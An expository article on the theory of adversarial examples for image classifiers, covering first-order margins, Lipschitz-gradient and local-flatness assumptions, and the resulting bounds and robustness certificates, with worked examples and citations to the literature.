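# Smoothness assumptions in the theory of adversarial examples: Lipschitz gradients, local flatness and lazy training

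## Background: classifiers, input gradients and small perturbations that fool them

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the alteration is too faint for a person to notice, but a neural network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy a wrong label with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the effect in deep networks, and no defence since then has removed it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judged in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that, after a decade of work, networks are still far worse than human vision at resisting such alterations.

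Much of the theory of adversarial examples starts from the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, a small, well-chosen step is enough to change the sign of a typical linear function. Neural networks are not linear, so theorems that extend this fact to them also need to assume that the network's gradient with respect to its input changes little over the short distance an attack covers. Assumptions of this type, called smoothness assumptions, are proven for some networks and remain in doubt for others.

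### Classifiers and their gradients

The simplest setting is binary classification. An input x is a list of d numbers; for an image, these are the brightness values of every pixel in every colour channel. A function f turns x into a single number, and the sign of f(x) determines the class. The points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. A network that sorts images into many classes computes one score per class, and f can be the difference between two scores when studying the network's choice between those two classes.

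The input gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of derivatives of f with respect to the d coordinates of x. It points in the direction f rises fastest, and its length |∇f(x)| is the rate of that rise. Training instead uses a gradient with respect to the network's weights. Lengths are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

An adversarial perturbation at x is a vector δ, much shorter than x, for which f(x + δ) and f(x) have opposite signs. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) use this definition in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. It compares the classifier's outputs at the two points and ignores the true label. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, also ignore the true label, and note that this makes little difference for a classifier that is already very accurate.

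### The parts of a network

A neural network builds f out of layers of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the sum. The most common activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which maps a sum t to max(0, t), leaving positive sums unchanged and setting negative sums to zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and f is linear inside each one. The input gradient can jump where two regions meet. With smooth activations such as the sigmoid, tanh and GELU, the gradient changes continuously.

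Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. A network with one hidden layer of width k, which most authors call a two-layer network, has the form

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ · x), summed over ℓ = 1, …, k,

where ψ is the activation, w_ℓ holds the weights of hidden neuron ℓ and a_ℓ is its weight in the output. The factor 1/√k keeps the output at a steady size as the network widens.

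Training starts from random weights, usually drawn with mean 0 and a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to the neuron. He initialisation, the version for ReLU networks, sets the variance to 2 divided by that number. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, justify this scale by noting that if the coordinates of x have a size of about 1, so do the sums that enter every neuron. With much smaller weights, the signal would shrink as it passed through a deep network. The scale also matters for adversarial examples because it determines the length of the input gradient before training.

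### The linear case

Suppose f(x) = w·x − b, with a fixed weight vector w and a number b. The input gradient is then w at every point, and the decision boundary is a hyperplane. Adding δ to the input changes f by w·δ. This change is at most |w||δ| in size, and is that large only when δ points along w or directly against it. The shortest perturbation that brings f to 0 is therefore δ = −f(x)w/|w|², which has length |f(x)|/|w|. A slightly longer step in the same direction changes the class.

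For a general f, the first-order margin at x is |f(x)|/|∇f(x)|. This would be the distance from x to the decision boundary if f were linear with the same value and gradient at x. It is therefore exact when f is linear and otherwise an estimate that may be inaccurate.

To estimate the distance |f(x)|/|w|, suppose that b = 0, that the d entries of w are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and that x is any input of length √d, so that its coordinates have a typical size of 1. Then f(x) = w·x is a sum of independent Gaussian terms with total variance |x|²/d = 1, so it is a standard Gaussian number and falls between −1 and 1 about two-thirds of the time. The squared length of w is a sum of d terms that average 1/d each, so it is close to 1 for large d. The distance is therefore about 1, although the input has length √d. Changing the variance of the weights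 doesn't affect this result, because multiplying w by a constant scales |f(x)| and |w| by the same factor.

A step of the same length in a random direction barely changes f. If u is a random vector of length 1, then w·u has a typical size of 1/√d, so random noise has to be about as long as the input before it changes f by 1. This is why a classifier can handle random noise well and still fail against a perturbation chosen to fool it.

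The input's length is thus about √d times the distance to the boundary, and this ratio grows with the resolution of the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, measured the corresponding quantity in trained networks. Their attack applies the linear formula repeatedly. At each step, it replaces f with its linear approximation at the current point and moves to where that approximation reaches zero, stopping when the label changes. The table compares the average perturbation they found, as a fraction of the input's length, with the value 1/√d from the random linear function. They tested two networks on each set of images.

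| Images | d | √d | 1/√d | Fraction measured by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 28 | 0.036 | 0.11 and 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 3,072 | about 55 | 0.018 | 0.023 and 0.030 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 224 × 224 pixels) | 150,528 | about 388 | 0.0026 | 0.0019 and 0.0027 |

The agreement is closer than one might expect from so crude a model, at least for the photographs. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension, because the networks and the number of classes also differ from row to row, and a network with a thousand classes has more boundaries for an attack to reach. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) reports a better-controlled experiment. It enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side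 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds dimensions but no information, and trained similar networks at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Strong regularisation against attacks flattened this trend and eventually removed it.

### Two scales for the input

Papers differ in how they scale inputs. Bubeck and colleagues place x on the sphere of radius √d, as in the calculation above, while others use the sphere of radius 1. A perturbation of length 1 on the larger sphere is equivalent to one of length 1/√d on the smaller. Comparing perturbation lengths across papers without rescaling can therefore introduce an error of a factor of 388 for images of ImageNet size.

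From here on, inputs have length √d. To convert to inputs of length 1, let z = x/√d and g(z) = f(x). Distances in z are shorter by a factor of √d, the gradient of g is longer by a factor of √d, and a bound on how fast the gradient changes per unit of distance is larger by a factor of d. The relative size of a perturbation, |δ|/|x|, is the same in both units. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms does not affect how large a perturbation must be, relative to the input, to change the sign of the output.

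Experiments on images mostly use another unit, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Daniely and Schacham avoided this mismatch by rescaling MNIST images to length 28, the square root of the number of pixels (784). They trained ReLU networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell even digits from odd ones. For most of 1,000 sampled images, gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation a few units long.

### Too non-linear, or too linear?

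Before researchers used the linear calculation to explain adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues had found them by optimisation. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose routine, to search for the shortest perturbation that would give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its permitted range. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. On MNIST, perturbations with a root-mean-square pixel change of about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of two networks with sigmoid activations to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but about half of them kept their correct label.

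They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, perhaps scattered as densely as the rational numbers among the reals, and attributed them to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Two of their own results fit this explanation poorly. First, linear classifiers with no hidden layer were also vulnerable, one of them at an average distortion of 0.062, practically the same as for the deeper networks. Second, the examples transferred between models. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, examples made for one network caused a 43% error rate in another network trained on entirely different images, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size.

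In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They argued that designers choose ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear networks are easy to train, but that the same property makes the networks easy to perturb. Their linear calculation limits the change to each coordinate rather than the Euclidean length of the perturbation. If each coordinate can change by at most ε, the perturbation that increases a linear function most changes every coordinate by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n coordinates and weights of average magnitude m, the output shifts by εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the shift can grow linearly with the dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this by noting that typical weights shrink like 1/√n, so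 the shift grows like ε√n, in agreement with the Euclidean calculation.

Applying this idea to a network gives the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input once and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of that gradient's sign. For logistic regression, a linear model, this is exactly the worst perturbation that changes no coordinate by more than ε. It raised the error rate on a task of distinguishing 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. With ε = 0.25 on the full set of MNIST digits, Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates of 99.9% for a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, a deep network with piecewise linear units. Along the attack direction, the maxout network's scores rose and fell in conspicuously straight segments.

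The linear account also predicts that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets, because a perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss to increase the loss. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, have since measured decision boundaries directly and found them close to the input throughout large, continuous subspaces, which supports Goodfellow's view over Szegedy's.

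The success of a single step does not show that the gradient stayed constant on the way to the boundary, however, because the step is long. A change of 0.25 in each of 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 7, roughly four times the length of the perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues had needed on the same digits. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the one-step method used perturbations between about 3.5 and 25 times as long as those of their iterative method on the same networks. Part of the gap arises because they gave the one-step attack a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Curvature may account for some of the rest.

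Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images, cut the maxout network's error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained this way remain vulnerable to attacks that take several steps, and they consider a theoretical understanding of this an open challenge. If f were linear around the input, the attacker would gain nothing by recomputing the gradient after each step.

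*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a more direct objection. It found that an image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the line between them crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. The result does refute exact linearity, but the gradient could still be nearly constant if each crossing changes it only a little, or if the changes largely cancel. Settling this requires measuring how much the gradient changes, not just counting regions.

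Researchers have also proposed explanations other than linearity. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism and propose superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues point to the extent of the region that a network confidently assigns to one class. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, this region spreads over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions and so passes close to almost any image.

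### What the linear calculation needs

The first-order margin can underestimate or overestimate the distance to the boundary. Let t be one coordinate of the input and let f = 1 + e^(−t). At t = 0 the function equals 2 and falls at rate 1, so the first-order margin is 2. But the slope shrinks toward zero as t grows, and f never drops below 1, so there is no boundary at any distance. The opposite error occurs when a function is almost flat at x but drops steeply a short distance away, so that the first-order margin is very large even though the boundary is close.

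Both functions fail for the same reason, a gradient that changes too much between x and the place where the boundary ought to be. Bartlett and colleagues put the requirement into an inequality. For any step u,

|f(x + u) − (f(x) + u·∇f(x))| ≤ |u| · max |∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)|,

where the maximum runs over all v no longer than u. The left side is the error of the linear prediction. The inequality holds because the change in f along the step is the sum of the gradient's contributions on the way, so the prediction can be wrong only as far as the gradient has moved. For the linear calculation to carry over, then, the change in the gradient must be small compared with |∇f(x)| itself, at every point within a distance of the order of the first-order margin. The gradient need not be constant across the whole input space. With inputs of length √d and a margin of about 1, the condition concerns only a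 small ball around x.

Dohmatob and colleagues use two assumptions to ensure that a classifier is nearly linear around an input. Lipschitz gradients limit the rate at which the gradient changes, and local flatness limits its total change within a fixed distance. Bartlett and colleagues proved that ReLU networks of constant depth with random weights are nearly linear in this way with high probability, under mild limits on their widths. They left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

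## Lipschitz gradients and local flatness: definitions and what each guarantees

Dohmatob and colleagues bound the distance to the decision boundary by putting separate conditions on the length of the gradient and on how much it changes. They impose these conditions on the positive region, where f(x) > 0, and study an attacker trying to push inputs out of it. The same analysis covers the negative region, because replacing f with −f swaps the two.

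### Conditions on the gradient

A classifier has strong gradients if, for some β > 0 and some small γ,

|∇f(x)| ≥ β for at least a fraction 1 − γ of the inputs in the positive class.

If the inequality holds at every point of the positive region, the gradients are uniformly strong. This condition constrains only the gradient's length, so its direction may differ completely between neighbouring inputs.

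A classifier has Lipschitz gradients if there is a finite number L such that

|∇f(x') − ∇f(x)| ≤ L|x' − x| for all x and x' in the positive region.

L limits how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. If f has second derivatives, they form a d × d matrix called the Hessian, whose norm is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. On a convex region (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points), the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L exactly when the Hessian has norm at most L at every point.

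Networks with bounded weights and sigmoid, tanh or GELU activations always have a finite L. With one hidden layer, for instance, the Hessian is

∇²f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ a_ℓ ψ''(w_ℓ · x) w_ℓ w_ℓᵀ,

and it stays bounded because ψ'' does. What matters is therefore the size of L, not its existence. Finding a small enough L for a deep network is a problem of its own, for which *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes upper bounds that hold either everywhere or relative to one chosen input.

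A classifier is locally flat, with radius R and tolerance θ, if

|∇f(x') − ∇f(x)| ≤ θ for all x and x' in the positive region with |x' − x| ≤ R.

The name "local flatness" can be misleading, because the condition requires that the gradient hardly change but allows the function itself to be steep. For example, a tilted plane satisfies the condition with θ = 0.

Lipschitz gradients imply local flatness. The gradient can change by at most LR over a distance of at most R, so θ = LR works for every R. The converse is false, because a locally flat function can have kinks, as ReLU networks do. For example, f(t) = t + 0.1·max(0, t) has slope 1 to the left of zero and 1.1 to the right. The slope never changes by more than 0.1, so f is locally flat with θ = 0.1 for any R. But two points on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close and still have slopes that differ by 0.1, so no finite L exists.

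The Hessian does not show this, because for a ReLU network it is zero wherever it exists. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, point out that a zero Hessian describes the network only very close to a point, and they measure the change in the gradient over a finite step instead. Bubeck and colleagues have the same problem in their proof for random ReLU networks. They directly bound the change in the gradient over a distance R, and need an extra argument for very short distances, where the gradient is not Lipschitz.

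### Lipschitz functions and curved boundaries

Two other properties have names similar to "Lipschitz gradients". The more common is Lipschitz continuity of f, the condition |f(x') − f(x)| ≤ K|x' − x|. For a differentiable function on a convex region, this is equivalent to |∇f| ≤ K, so it limits the gradient's length, not how much the gradient changes. Lipschitz continuity and Lipschitz gradients do not imply each other. The function |t| is Lipschitz with K = 1, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The function t² has Lipschitz gradients because its slope changes at the constant rate 2, but it is not Lipschitz on the whole real line because it becomes steeper without limit.

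Plain Lipschitz continuity gives a certificate of robustness, meaning a radius within which no perturbation can change the class. Since f falls by at most K per unit of distance, the boundary is at least f(x)/K away. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe ten years of work on networks built so that K is known in advance. They note that almost every feed-forward network of standard layers is Lipschitz with some K, attention layers being the exception. They add that the easily computed estimate of K, the product of the layers' constants, is usually far too large. A certificate of this kind cannot show that a classifier is vulnerable. For example, the constant function f = 1 is Lipschitz with K = 0 and has no boundary.

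The other property is the curvature of the decision boundary. Let z be a point on the boundary where the gradient is not zero, H the Hessian of f at z, and v a vector of length 1 tangent to the boundary. The curvature of the boundary in the direction v is, up to its sign,

vᵀHv / |∇f(z)|.

This expression leaves out how f bends in the direction of the gradient, and it divides by the gradient's length. As a result, boundary curvature depends only on the shape of the boundary, while L depends on the score f used to describe it. For example, f(x) = e^(w·x) − 1 bends more sharply as w·x grows, but its boundary is the hyperplane w·x = 0, which has no curvature. Doubling f also doubles L without moving the boundary. Lipschitz gradients do limit the curvature at z to L/|∇f(z)|, but this limit is weak where the gradient is short.

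Several earlier results depend on the curvature of the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) defines curvature using balls that touch the boundary from one side without crossing it. If the curvature is at most κ, balls of radius 1/κ fit. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) models the boundary near each input as a quadratic surface, and shows that an attacker needs a shorter step in a given direction when the surface curves towards the input than when it is flat. Dohmatob and colleagues object that curvature conditions in work of this second kind are hard to check in practice because they refer to the boundary point closest to each input. Checking them requires finding the boundary first, whereas one can sample the change in the gradient around the input itself.

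### Bounds on the distance to the boundary

Fix an input x in the positive region, and write f for the value f(x) and g for the gradient length |∇f(x)|. Written as an integral, the error of the linear prediction for a step u is

f(x + u) − f − ∇f(x)·u = ∫₀¹ (∇f(x + tu) − ∇f(x))·u dt.

If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, the difference inside the integral has length at most Lt|u|. Integrating over t shows that the linear prediction is off by at most L|u|²/2.

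A certificate follows by assuming the worst. A step of length s lowers the linear prediction by at most gs, and the error can lower the function by at most a further Ls²/2. The function therefore stays positive as long as f − gs − Ls²/2 > 0. Solving the quadratic equation shows that the boundary is at a distance of at least

2f / (g + √(g² + 2Lf)).

For a guarantee of vulnerability, take a step of length s directly against the gradient. The linear prediction then falls by exactly gs, and the error can raise the function by at most Ls²/2. The class must change once f − gs + Ls²/2 reaches zero. It does reach zero if 2Lf ≤ g², and in that case the distance to the boundary is at most

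2f / (g + √(g² − 2Lf)).

Both arguments follow a straight line only until it first meets the boundary, so the condition needs to hold only in the positive region.

How tight these bounds are depends on q = 2Lf/g². The lower bound is the first-order margin f/g multiplied by 2/(1 + √(1 + q)), and the upper bound is f/g multiplied by 2/(1 + √(1 − q)). Rescaling the output or the input leaves q unchanged, so whether L is small has to be judged relative to g²/f. For any q up to 1, the true distance lies between 0.83 and 2 times the first-order margin. Dohmatob and colleagues derive the upper bound and use this factor of 2 to simplify it to 2f/g.

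Under local flatness the error of the linear prediction is at most θ|u| for steps no longer than R. The same reasoning now leads to linear equations. The distance to the boundary is

at least f/(g + θ) and at most f/(g − θ),

provided that θ is smaller than g and both values lie within R. If f/(g + θ) is larger than R, the certificate covers only the radius R.

The upper bound is an instance of a theorem on solving equations that Graves published in 1950. *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method* (Polyak and Tremba, 2017) restates it for systems of equations. In this version, the difference between a map and a linear map has Lipschitz constant at most C within a ball of radius ρ, and the linear map's smallest singular value μ exceeds C. The equation then has a solution whenever the norm of its right-hand side is at most ρ(μ − C). For a single function, with C = θ,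 μ = g and ρ = R, the boundary therefore lies within R if f ≤ R(g − θ). The theorem doesn't require the map to be differentiable everywhere, so it also applies to ReLU networks, which have kinks.

### A worked example

Suppose f = 1 and g = 2, so the first-order margin is 0.5. The table gives the range of distances each assumption allows.

| Assumption | Boundary at least this far away | Boundary at most this far away |
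|---|---|---|
| f is exactly linear | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lipschitz gradients, L = 1 | 0.449 | 0.586 |
| Lipschitz gradients, L = 2 | 0.414 | 1 |
| Lipschitz gradients, L = 3 | 0.387 | no bound |
| Local flatness, θ = 0.2, R at least 0.556 | 0.455 | 0.556 |

As L grows, the certificate shrinks slowly, but the guarantee of vulnerability weakens faster and disappears when L passes g²/(2f) = 2. A better proof would not restore the guarantee. For example, the function 1 − 2s + 1.5s² has the value 1 and a slope of length 2 at s = 0, and its slope changes at the rate 3 everywhere. Its lowest value is 1/3, at s = 2/3, so it never reaches zero and there is no boundary.

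A sphere of radius r shows that neither Lipschitz bound can be improved. For a point outside the sphere, let f(x) = (|x|² − r²)/2. The gradient norm is g = |x| and the Lipschitz constant is L = 1, so the upper bound equals |x| − r, the exact distance to the sphere. For a point inside, let f(x) = (r² − |x|²)/2. The values of g and L are the same, and the lower bound equals the exact distance, r − |x|. Both bounds are exact because the gradient norm changes at the maximum rate L = 1 allows on the way to the boundary, decreasing from outside and increasing from inside.

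Deriving the upper bound through flatness gives a weaker result than using the Lipschitz gradient directly. In the example with L = 1, we set θ = R and require 1/(2 − R) ≤ R, which holds only at R = 1, so the bound rises from 0.586 to 1. It is weaker because flatness allows the gradient to change by the full θ immediately, while a Lipschitz gradient can change by at most L times the distance moved. Flatness is the appropriate condition for ReLU networks, whose gradients can jump.

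If the sign of the curvature is known, one side of the estimate does not require a value of L. The graph of a convex function lies above all its tangent planes, so the function cannot reach zero before its linear approximation does. Dohmatob and colleagues use this to prove that for convex f the distance to the boundary is at least f/g. The first-order margin is then a certificate by itself, though the function may never reach zero, as with 1 + e^(−t).

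### Vulnerability and robustness from one assumption

Research showing that networks are easy to fool and research proving them robust thus use the same assumption. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the same lower bound, with different symbols, in their work on robust training. They study the training loss and assume that near x it equals its quadratic approximation. In their formula, the largest eigenvalue ν of the loss's Hessian at x replaces L, and the gap between the loss and the level at which the class changes replaces f. They derive their upper bound differently, by taking a step along the eigenvector for ν, where upward curvature raises the loss and so helps the attacker. This bound therefore holds for any ν ≥ 0, but it requires the loss to be quadratic over the whole step.

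Their two bounds agree when the gradient points along that eigenvector. On CIFAR-10, the alignment between the gradient and the eigenvector averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples. Parallel vectors have an alignment of 1, and random ones about 0.02. The upper bound is at most about 2.3 times the first-order margin when the alignment is 0.43, and at most about 1.1 times when it is 0.90.

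From this analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that low curvature makes classifiers robust. This is compatible with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. Low curvature keeps the true distance close to f/g, which favours the defender if f/g is large and the attacker if it is small compared with the input. The benefit they derive holds only when f and g are fixed, in which case a function that is free to curve downwards can reach zero sooner than a nearly linear one.

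Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, make fuller use of the same information by keeping track of the sign of the curvature. They start from a lower bound m < 0 and an upper bound M > 0 on the eigenvalues of the Hessian of f. Finding the closest boundary point means minimising |x' − x|²/2 over all x' with f(x') = 0, which is hard because f is not convex. They replace the constraint with a term ηf(x') added to the objective. The Hessian of the sum is I + η∇²f, where I is the identity matrix. It has no negative eigenvalues for any η between −1/M and −1/m, so the sum is convex and its minimum is easy to compute. The largest minimum over these η gives a certified distance.

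When the minimiser lies exactly on the boundary, the certificate equals the true distance and the minimiser is the closest adversarial example. Singla and Feizi found such provably closest points in 44%, 23% and 20% of cases for networks of two, three and four layers trained on MNIST. For other inputs the certificate is still valid but may be smaller than the true distance, and it becomes useless if m and M are far from the true eigenvalues. A similar calculation finds the worst perturbation within a ball of given radius, again with a check that shows whether the answer is exact.

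Certificates can also do without second derivatives. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, define ω(ε) as the largest error of the linear approximation, in the direction that hurts the classifier, over all inputs and all steps of length at most ε. In the notation used here, no perturbation shorter than ε changes the class if

f − ω(ε) ≥ gε.

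Setting ω(ε) = Lε²/2 gives the lower bound for Lipschitz gradients, and setting ω(ε) = θε gives the lower bound for local flatness. Finlay and Oberman prefer bounds based on ω(ε) to the certificate f/K because K measures the steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from x. But for networks of realistic size they can only estimate ω(ε) by sampling, so in practice they compute a heuristic measure of robustness, not a proof.

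### The error of one gradient step

The upper bounds come from moving in a straight line against the gradient at x, so they also describe an attack that computes the gradient only once. Bubeck and colleagues isolate this in a lemma. Choose the change η that the step is meant to produce, and let

δ = η∇f(x)/g².

If f were linear, the step δ would change it by exactly η. The lemma states that

|f(x + δ) − (f + η)| ≤ |η| · max |∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)| / g,

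where the maximum runs over all v no longer than |η|/g, the length of the step.

The proof uses the integral formula above with u = δ. Since ∇f(x)·δ = η, the left side is the error that the lemma bounds. The right side is at most |δ| times the largest change in the gradient along the step, and |δ| = |η|/g.

Bubeck and colleagues state the lemma for any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, which is slightly too general because the integral formula can fail for such functions. For example, Cantor's staircase is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Adding it to a linear function therefore changes how much the function rises without changing its gradient almost everywhere. Neural networks with the usual activations are Lipschitz on bounded sets, which rules out this behaviour, so the slip does not affect the paper's results.

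Suppose that the gradient changes by at most θ < g over the length of the step. The attacker picks a negative η to change the class. After the step, the function is at most f − |η|(1 − θ/g), which is negative once |η| exceeds f/(1 − θ/g). The step's length is then just over f/(g − θ), the upper bound for local flatness. No attack can succeed with a step shorter than f/(g + θ). With g = 2 and θ = 0.2, a single gradient step therefore needs to be at most about 22% longer than the best possible perturbation.

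With Lipschitz gradients alone, the attacker can also step too far. For f = 1, g = 2 and L = 1, the bound 1 − 2s + s²/2 is negative only for s between 0.586 and 3.414. Beyond 3.414, the function may be positive again.

### A floor under the gradient

All the guarantees of vulnerability so far start from the gradient at x and assume a limit on how much it changes. That limit is unnecessary if f is differentiable and |∇f| ≥ β throughout the positive region, because every x in that region is then within f(x)/β of the boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that perturbations of length ε can fool the classifier on at least the fraction of positive inputs with f(x) ≤ βε.

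This holds because moving from x directly against the gradient lowers f by at least β per unit of distance, so f reaches zero along a path of length at most f(x)/β. The path may curve, but the straight-line distance between its ends cannot exceed its length, so the zero lies within f(x)/β of x.

This argument has a gap, because if the gradient is discontinuous, there may be no path that follows it. A general theorem on functions in metric spaces fills the gap. The survey *Metric Regularity. Theory and Applications* (2015) lists it as the "basic lemma on error bounds", and *Curves of Descent* (Drusvyatskiy, Ioffe and Lewis, 2012) gives a short proof. That paper replaces the length of the gradient with the slope, the fastest rate at which the function decreases as one moves away from a point. For a differentiable function the two are equal.

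To prove the theorem, let f⁺ equal f where f is positive and 0 elsewhere, and choose a rate ρ slightly below β. Ekeland's variational principle, which applies to functions that are bounded below, guarantees a point y within f(x)/ρ of x from which f⁺ cannot fall by more than ρ per unit of distance in moving to any other point. The slope of f⁺ at y is therefore at most ρ. Everywhere in the positive region the slope is at least β, which exceeds ρ, so y must lie outside that region. The distance from x to the boundary is therefore at most f(x)/ρ, and letting ρ approach β gives the theorem.

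For ReLU networks, the distinction between gradient and slope matters. The function 1 + |t| is a small ReLU network, 1 + max(0, t) + max(0, −t). Its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at t = 0, where it does not exist, but the function never falls below 1. The slope at t = 0 is zero, so the theorem does not apply. Dohmatob and colleagues state their result for differentiable f but illustrate it with random ReLU networks, whose gradient lengths have a positive lower bound wherever the gradients exist. Extending the result to such networks requires ruling out minima like the one at t = 0, which local flatness does. If the gradients on all sides of a kink differ by at most θ, and each has length at least β > θ, then moving against any one of them lowers the function at a rate of at least β − θ.

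Requiring the gradient norm to be at least β over the whole positive region is also a strong assumption. If the region is bounded, f has a maximum inside it, where the gradient vanishes. The version that Drusvyatskiy and colleagues prove requires the bound only at points where the function lies between 0 and f(x), and only within a ball around x whose radius is slightly more than f(x)/β.

The existence proof uses smoothness only to turn the gradient's length at x into a lower bound on its length throughout a ball around x. If the gradient at x has length g and changes by at most θ within the ball, its length there is at least g − θ, and by the theorem, the boundary is within a distance f/(g − θ) of x. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, its length at a distance s from x is at least g − Ls. A downhill walk of length s then lowers the function by at least gs − Ls²/2, which again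 gives the upper bound for Lipschitz gradients.

Polyak and Tremba describe the same trade-off for systems of equations. They prove that if the floor μ holds throughout a ball and the derivative is Lipschitz, a solution lies within |y|/μ of the starting point, where y is the right-hand side. This distance does not depend on L. They note that L is often fairly easy to estimate but μ is not. Measuring the floor μ₀ only at the starting point is much simpler, but the result then becomes local. It requires |y| < μ₀²/(4L), and the distance doubles to 2|y|/μ₀. For a single function, the quadratic calculation above gives the same doubled distance but allows twice as large a value, f ≤ g²/(2L).

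An upper bound on the gradient's length, |∇f| ≤ K, amounts to Lipschitz continuity of f. Together with the lower bound β, it places the distance to the boundary between f/K and f/β. If the gradient has length 1 everywhere, both limits equal f, so the score is itself the distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to have this property, called signed distance classifiers, for which the certified radius equals the size of the shortest adversarial perturbation.

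A lower bound on the gradient's length guarantees that the decision boundary is close, but it does not tell the attacker which direction to move, because the downhill path may turn. A single gradient step is guaranteed to work only if the gradient's direction is stable as well as its length.

### Small curvature with a vanishing gradient

The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns a score t into a probability. Let f(t) = σ(t) − ½, so that the boundary is at t = 0. At the input t = 10, the predicted probability is almost 1. The sigmoid is saturated there, with f = 0.49995, close to its limit of ½, and a slope of only 0.000045. The first-order margin is about 11,000, although the boundary is 10 away.

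The slope changes at a rate of at most 0.096 anywhere, and at a far lower rate near t = 10, so the curvature is not the problem. Within a distance of 5, the slope changes by at most 0.0066, but that is almost 150 times the slope at t = 10 itself. θ is therefore much larger than g, and flatness gives no upper bound. The Lipschitz-gradient condition, 2Lf ≤ g², fails by a factor of tens of millions.

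The certificates still hold, because they do not depend on g being large. The Lipschitz-gradient certificate, with L = 0.096, places the boundary at least 3.2 away. The plain Lipschitz certificate, with a maximum slope of ¼, places it at least 2.0 away. The slope between t = 0 and t = 10 is never below 0.000045, so the floor theorem places the boundary within 11,000, an upper bound that is correct but useless.

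The problem comes from the choice of score. The function t has the same sign as σ(t) − ½ everywhere, so it describes the same classifier, but its slope is always 1 and its L is zero. The linear calculation applied to t gives the distance 10 exactly. It therefore makes sense to apply the conditions to a network's raw scores, called logits, rather than to the probabilities computed from them.

The same effect can make a network look robust when it is not. Finlay and Oberman discuss a form of defensive distillation that raises the temperature of the network's final softmax layer, which pushes all output probabilities towards equality. This shrinks the gradients, but it also shrinks the gap between the correct class and the others, so the certified distance does not grow. Lowering the temperature towards zero is no better, because the Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the outputs approach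 0 and 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also warn that small gradients can hinder gradient-based attacks while leaving the network just as vulnerable to small perturbations.

### A nearly linear function with a wild gradient

The opposite case is f(s) = s + 0.01·sin(10,000s). Its values never differ from s by more than 0.01, so its graph would look like a straight line. But its slope is 1 + 100·cos(10,000s), which oscillates between −99 and 101. L is a million, and θ is larger than the slope over any useful radius. The slope also passes through zero repeatedly, so its size has no positive lower bound.

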